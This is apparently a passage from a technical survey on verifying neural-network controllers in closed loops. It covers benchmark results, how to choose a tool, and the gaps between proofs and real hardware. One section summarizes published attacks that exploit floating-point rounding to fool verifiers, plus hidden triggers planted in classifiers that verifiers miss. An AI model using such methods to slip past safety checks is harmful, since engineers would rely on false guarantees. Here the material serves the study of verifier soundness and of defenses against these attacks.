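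JuliaReach and NNV became up to ten times as fast on some versions of TORA between 2023 and 2024, but the competition's results have changed little since. In 2025, the returning tools proved only one more property, and the 2026 results were essentially the same as those from 2025. Further progress is difficult to measure because the remaining benchmarks are either easy for several tools or too hard for nearly all of them.

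### Choosing a method

The plant usually rules out more tools than the network does. The table gives suggested starting points, based on the results in this and earlier sections.

| Problem | First method to try | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant in discrete time, small ReLU controller | Exact star sets, hybrid zonotopes or mixed-integer programs | Number of undecided neurons |
| Linear plant in discrete time, deeper controller | Linear bound propagation with splitting | Wrapping, number of uncertain variables |
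| Nonlinear plant in continuous time | CORA, then CROWN-Reach or POLAR-Express | Growth of errors, number of cells |
| Nonlinear plant in discrete time | CORA if the plant rotates its state, otherwise CLIPPER | Length of the set description, wrapping |
| Controller that acts continuously | immrax | Strongly coupled state variables |

For a nonlinear plant in continuous time, CORA is a reasonable first choice because it solved most of the benchmarks with little splitting. If it returns "unknown", CROWN-Reach is worth trying, especially if only a few dimensions of the initial set are wide enough to need splitting. JuliaReach is very fast when the initial set is small and the controller is smooth, as on TORA with the sigmoid controller.

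Some tools work only with certain activation functions. Verisig 2.0 and RINO require smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, and OvertPoly requires ReLU. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, POLAR-Express and CLIPPER accept all three. With sigmoid or tanh, every neuron adds some error, so how well the tool preserves dependency matters more.

These results provide little information about large networks. The competition's controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs that act on the plant. Linear bound propagation is the most promising method for larger controllers, because verifiers that use it can already analyze much larger networks outside a control loop.

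Extending the analysis to a closed loop is still difficult, as CLIPPER's test on the image-based braking system shows. The experiments took 120 hours on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Of the 1,116 regions that CLIPPER newly proved safe, 1,105 followed from the simple bound on braking distance, and only 11 depended on analyzing the network.

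## What a verified result proves about the real loop

A "verified" result proves a statement about equations. The statement applies to a real car or aircraft only if the equations cover what the machine can do, the deployed network computes what the analyzed one does, and the tool's code is correct. On some benchmarks, tools return opposite results because they analyze different equations.

### Held and continuous feedback

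The competition's single pendulum starts up to 1.175 radians from upright and must be within 1 radian of upright from half a second onward. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove this when the control input is held constant between updates. immrax, which models the network as updating the input continuously, finds that the requirement does not hold. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set in which the pendulum is still more than 1 radian from upright at half a second.

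Verifying the same controller with periodic updates and with continuous feedback can give opposite results that are both correct. Take the plant ẋ = u with the controller u = −x, starting at x = 1. If the controller updates once per second, the held input −1 brings the state to exactly 0 after one second, while continuous feedback leaves it at e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A requirement that |x| be at most 0.1 at one second is therefore true for the first system and false for the second. With a period of three seconds, the held system jumps from 1 to −2 to 4 and diverges, while the continuous one still converges to 0. A proof for either system therefore does not carry over to the other without further work.

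In the pendulum, holding the input probably helps because it delays the controller's response by half a sampling period on average. As the pendulum swings back, a continuous controller can weaken its push at once, while a held command keeps its earlier strength until the next sample.

Most real controllers run on digital computers, so a model that holds each command constant between samples is usually closer to the hardware than one with continuous feedback. An engineer can transfer a proof from the continuous model by treating the difference between the held and continuous commands as a disturbance. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, the state moves at a speed of at most V, and the sampling period is τ, this difference is at most LVτ.

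The held model is also an idealization if it assumes that the network computes its output instantly. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) requires only that the computation finish within the control period. This delay can greatly change the loop's behavior. If each command in the example takes effect one second late and the first command is 0, the state repeats the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. A tool can model the delay by storing the previous command as an extra state variable.

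### Replacing the differential equation

Akinwande and colleagues report that the specifications for the single pendulum and the two TORA problems with a goal set are false, although continuous-time tools prove all three. They follow the competition's rule for discrete time and use forward Euler steps, which last 0.5 seconds in these TORA problems.

The TORA result can be checked by hand. Apart from a small force from the arm, the spring turns the pair (position, speed) around the origin without changing its distance from it. An Euler step of length h multiplies that distance by √(1 + h²), which is 1.118 for h = 0.5. The cart starts outside the goal, at least 0.864 from the origin. After one step, it is at least 0.94 away, even allowing for the arm. The distance then keeps growing, because the arm can change it by at most 0.05 per step. The farthest point of the goal is only 0.922 from the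 origin, so no controller could bring the Euler version of the cart to its goal.

For the pendulum, an Euler step ignores the acceleration within the step when it updates the angle. Suppose a constant acceleration brings the pendulum from its worst starting state to exactly 1 radian after half a second. Ten Euler steps with the same acceleration end at 1.0275 radians, so a controller with a margin smaller than 0.0275 radians can pass in continuous time and fail in the Euler version.

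Both groups of tools are correct, but for a physical cart the continuous-time proof is the relevant one. A better integration rule would narrow the gap. Xie and Alanwar use the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, whose error per step is of order h⁵ for a step of length h. For the cart's oscillation and a step of 0.5 seconds, that error is about 0.0002, compared with 0.11 for Euler. Adding a proven bound on this error would barely loosen the enclosure.

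### Rounding in the tool

Computers round almost every result, so a calculated bound can fall slightly on the wrong side of the true bound. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a network verifier that does this for every operation, but only on ordinary processors, and users can turn it off to save time.

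Tools for control loops handle rounding errors differently. JuliaReach's plant solver uses interval arithmetic, OVERT shifts its piecewise linear bounds outward, and CORA ignores rounding errors. The proof checker's results for JuliaReach showed that interval arithmetic alone does not guarantee a correct implementation.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such errors. They attacked MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier for image classifiers:

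1. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that small pixel changes would not alter its classification.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the deployed network misclassified the image.

The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, and in half of those that used a fast convolution routine with larger rounding errors. CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove any of the dimmed images robust, so the attack did not apply to it. But Jia and Rinard got a wrong result from CROWN with a network they built for the purpose.

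*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a similar attack that succeeded on 15% of attempts against a digit classifier when ordinary software measured the size of the change. With exact measurement, the success rate was lower but not zero. The paper proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding as a defense.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Outward rounding keeps a proof valid for the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network is a different function because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

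Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neurons that compute sums of this kind and used them as hidden triggers in a digit classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others, depending on the numerical precision, software library, processor and number of images processed together. They tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN and two zonotope methods. All ten missed the trigger based on precision and the hardest of the triggers based on the order of addition, although that second trigger never fired in the eight environments tested.

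They also prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding can miss results that arise when the additions are done in a different order. A proof can cover the deployed network if the hardware always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the hardware's precision and rounding rule. A small onboard processor that runs fixed, single-threaded code may meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also address the computation that actually runs.

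These attacks target single passes through classifiers, and they need either a margin close to zero or a maliciously built network. In a control loop, a tool can account for ordinary rounding by adding an error of ±ε to each command. The running example then becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) plus an error of at most 0.5ε, and the accumulated effect never exceeds ε. The effect can grow if the plant is unstable and the controller corrects it poorly.

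Controllers that choose among fixed commands need more care, because a tiny error can change which score is highest. On VerticalCAS, CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible. For the result to hold for the deployed network as well, the gap between the two highest scores must exceed the rounding error.

The value of ε has to come from a separate analysis. Rounding errors are larger when engineers quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) points out that control theorists already model quantized feedback as a bounded perturbation, but that no generally applicable error bound for networks exists. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such bounds for ReLU networks. For the two smallest input ranges on ACAS Xu,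 its bounds were on average 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier method, but the earlier method gave narrower bounds for larger ranges. This could limit the use of the new bounds in a loop whose enclosures become wide.

### How developers check the tools

The usual test is to simulate random trajectories and check whether any leaves the enclosure. This test revealed the CORA bug in the POLAR-Express comparison. Xie and Alanwar applied it at every step, using many random starting states and the corners of the initial set, and found no violations.

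Random simulations rarely reach the extremes. If the final states are spread evenly over an interval, the highest of 1,000 samples falls short of the upper end by about 0.1% of the width on average. With six variables, the chance that a random starting state lies within 1% of a given corner in every dimension is one in a trillion. Testing the corners helps, but a nonlinear system may have its extremes elsewhere. A loose bound can also hide a bug. If the true set is ±0.5 and a correct calculation would return ±1.5, a faulty result of ±1.2 still contains every simulated state. With tighter settings, the same bug could exclude reachable states.

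*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers more severely by using networks with known counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. It revealed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of the benchmark for that competition. Every property in that version is false, so a "verified" answer probably indicates a bug.

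The control-loop competition has no comparable benchmark. Its false specifications for the airplane and the double pendulum are violated when every initial value is at its maximum, a case any developer would check first. Agreement between tools is reassuring, but the tools are not fully independent. Both immrax and CROWN-Reach use CROWN, and several tools have relied on Flow*.

"Falsified" answers also differ in strength. JuliaReach and CORA use validated simulation, which encloses the violating trajectory, while CROWN-Reach uses ordinary simulation, which does not prove the violation.

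The competition runs every tool from a Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, so others can reproduce the results. A rerun would also reproduce any bug, but it can expose mistakes in reporting. For example, the 2026 results table marks immrax's attitude control result as "falsified", while the accompanying text states that the tool verified the benchmark. The report's closing discussion also names attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which adds to the confusion. The immrax team shows a violating trajectory for the pendulum, but only a reachable set for attitude control, which cannot establish a violation. This makes the text more likely to be right than the table, but only a rerun or a counterexample could settle it.

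### Horizon, plant model and sensors

A tool can sometimes extend a proof from a fixed horizon to unlimited time by showing that the enclosure returns to the initial set. In the running example, the zonotope enclosure after one period is ±0.75, which lies inside the initial set of ±1. The same argument applies to every later period, so the state never leaves ±1.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead divide the state space into cells and compute which cells the system can enter next from each one. They follow these transitions until no new cells appear. The search must end because the number of cells is finite, and its result holds for any length of time. The number of cells limits this approach to plants with few state variables.

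A proof also depends on the plant's parameters. The single-pendulum benchmark sets friction to 0 and gravity to 1, so its proofs do not apply to a pendulum on Earth with the stated mass and length in kilograms and meters. If a parameter is constant but uncertain, a tool can treat it as an extra state variable, as it does with the held input. The usual remedy for effects missing from the model is to add a bounded disturbance large enough to cover the difference between the model and the real system. A finite number of measurements cannot prove that the bound is large enough, although they can show that it is too small.

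What a verified result proves also depends on whether the disturbance can change over time. The unicycle benchmark includes an acceleration error of up to 0.0001. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, while CLIPPER's model allows a new value in every step. For an undamped oscillator ẍ = −x + w that starts at rest, a constant w of size ε moves the state by at most 2ε. If w instead reverses at the end of every swing, each swing reaches 2ε farther than the one before, so the motion grows without limit. The unicycle's error is so small that the distinction probably has little effect.

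Most benchmarks assume that the controller receives the exact state. Everett and colleagues allow bounded sensor noise. In the running example, noise of up to ±0.05 changes the next state from 0.5x to 0.5x ± 0.025, so the state still settles to within ±0.05 of zero. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses the same problem by solving a partial differential equation over the state space.

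Cameras are harder to model because no simple bound describes all the images they might record. For their taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the camera with a generative network that produces 8 × 16 grayscale images from the aircraft's position and heading. Two more inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent variation in the scene. A proof for this system covers every image the generator can produce within those limits, but it doesn't cover glare on a wet runway if the generator never learned to produce it.
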